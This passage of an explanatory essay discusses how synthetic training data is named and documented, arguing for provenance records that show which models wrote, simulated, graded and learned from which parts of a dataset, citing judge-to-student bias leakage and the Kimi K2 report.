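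*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) also repeated its experiments with another model family. The same simulator design showed the most variable errors in the simulated user's behaviour after five turns with both Gemini and Qwen. Developers can use such repetitions to check that a result does not depend on one model family, but each repetition tests only the roles in which they replace the model.

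### Names and records

For most technical claims, researchers could replace the term "synthetic data" with the more precise "distilled answers", "generated problems", "simulated users" and "AI feedback". But Californian and European disclosure rules already use the broad term, and a lawyer who wants to know whether a company has trained on a competitor's output needs a word that covers all these practices.

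Qualifying the term is easier, but the qualifier has to name the part of the data that is synthetic. "40% of the answers are synthetic" is still incomplete, but readers at least know that the student model learned to reproduce those answers. Offenhuber distinguishes idealised datasets from algorithms, disguised observations, imitations of real datasets and wholly invented training data. Almost everything generated for Kimi K2 falls into his last category, while under Cofone and colleagues' scheme it would mostly count as simulated. Both schemes help with questions about where data came from, but neither distinguishes an unrealistic simulated user from an unreliable AI judge.

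A better remedy is to publish a record of which model produced what. The airline might report that model A wrote the cases and the answers, model B played the passengers, model A graded the conversations, and employees checked 500 of the answers. Readers could then see that model A had graded its own work. The record would also need to show which models each one had learned from. In the leakage experiments, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge passed on nearly as much bias as the judge itself, and listing it only as "Mistral" would have hidden the connection.

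Parts of such a record already exist. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a list of questions for developers about how they collected and processed a dataset. PROV, a web standard from 2013, provides a vocabulary for stating what an item derives from, which process generated it and who was responsible. A developer could use PROV to describe each part of a training record, but the standard doesn't require this. The European form comes closer to a requirement, but developers don't have to state on it which model generated which part.

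The lack of records already limits research. Li and colleagues wanted to measure leakage on public leaderboards, but found few publicly documented pairs of teacher and student models, so they had to rely on three versions of Vicuna, an early chat model. A leaderboard with a GPT-4 judge ranked these an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did. This suggests leakage, but three models are far too few to confirm it.

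The Kimi Team's unusually detailed report has a similar gap. It explains what the simulated users, the tool simulator and the judge do in the pipeline but does not name the models behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether all three used the same model family. A company that considers those names a trade secret could show the full record to an auditor and publish only whether any judge shares a lineage with a model whose output it graded.
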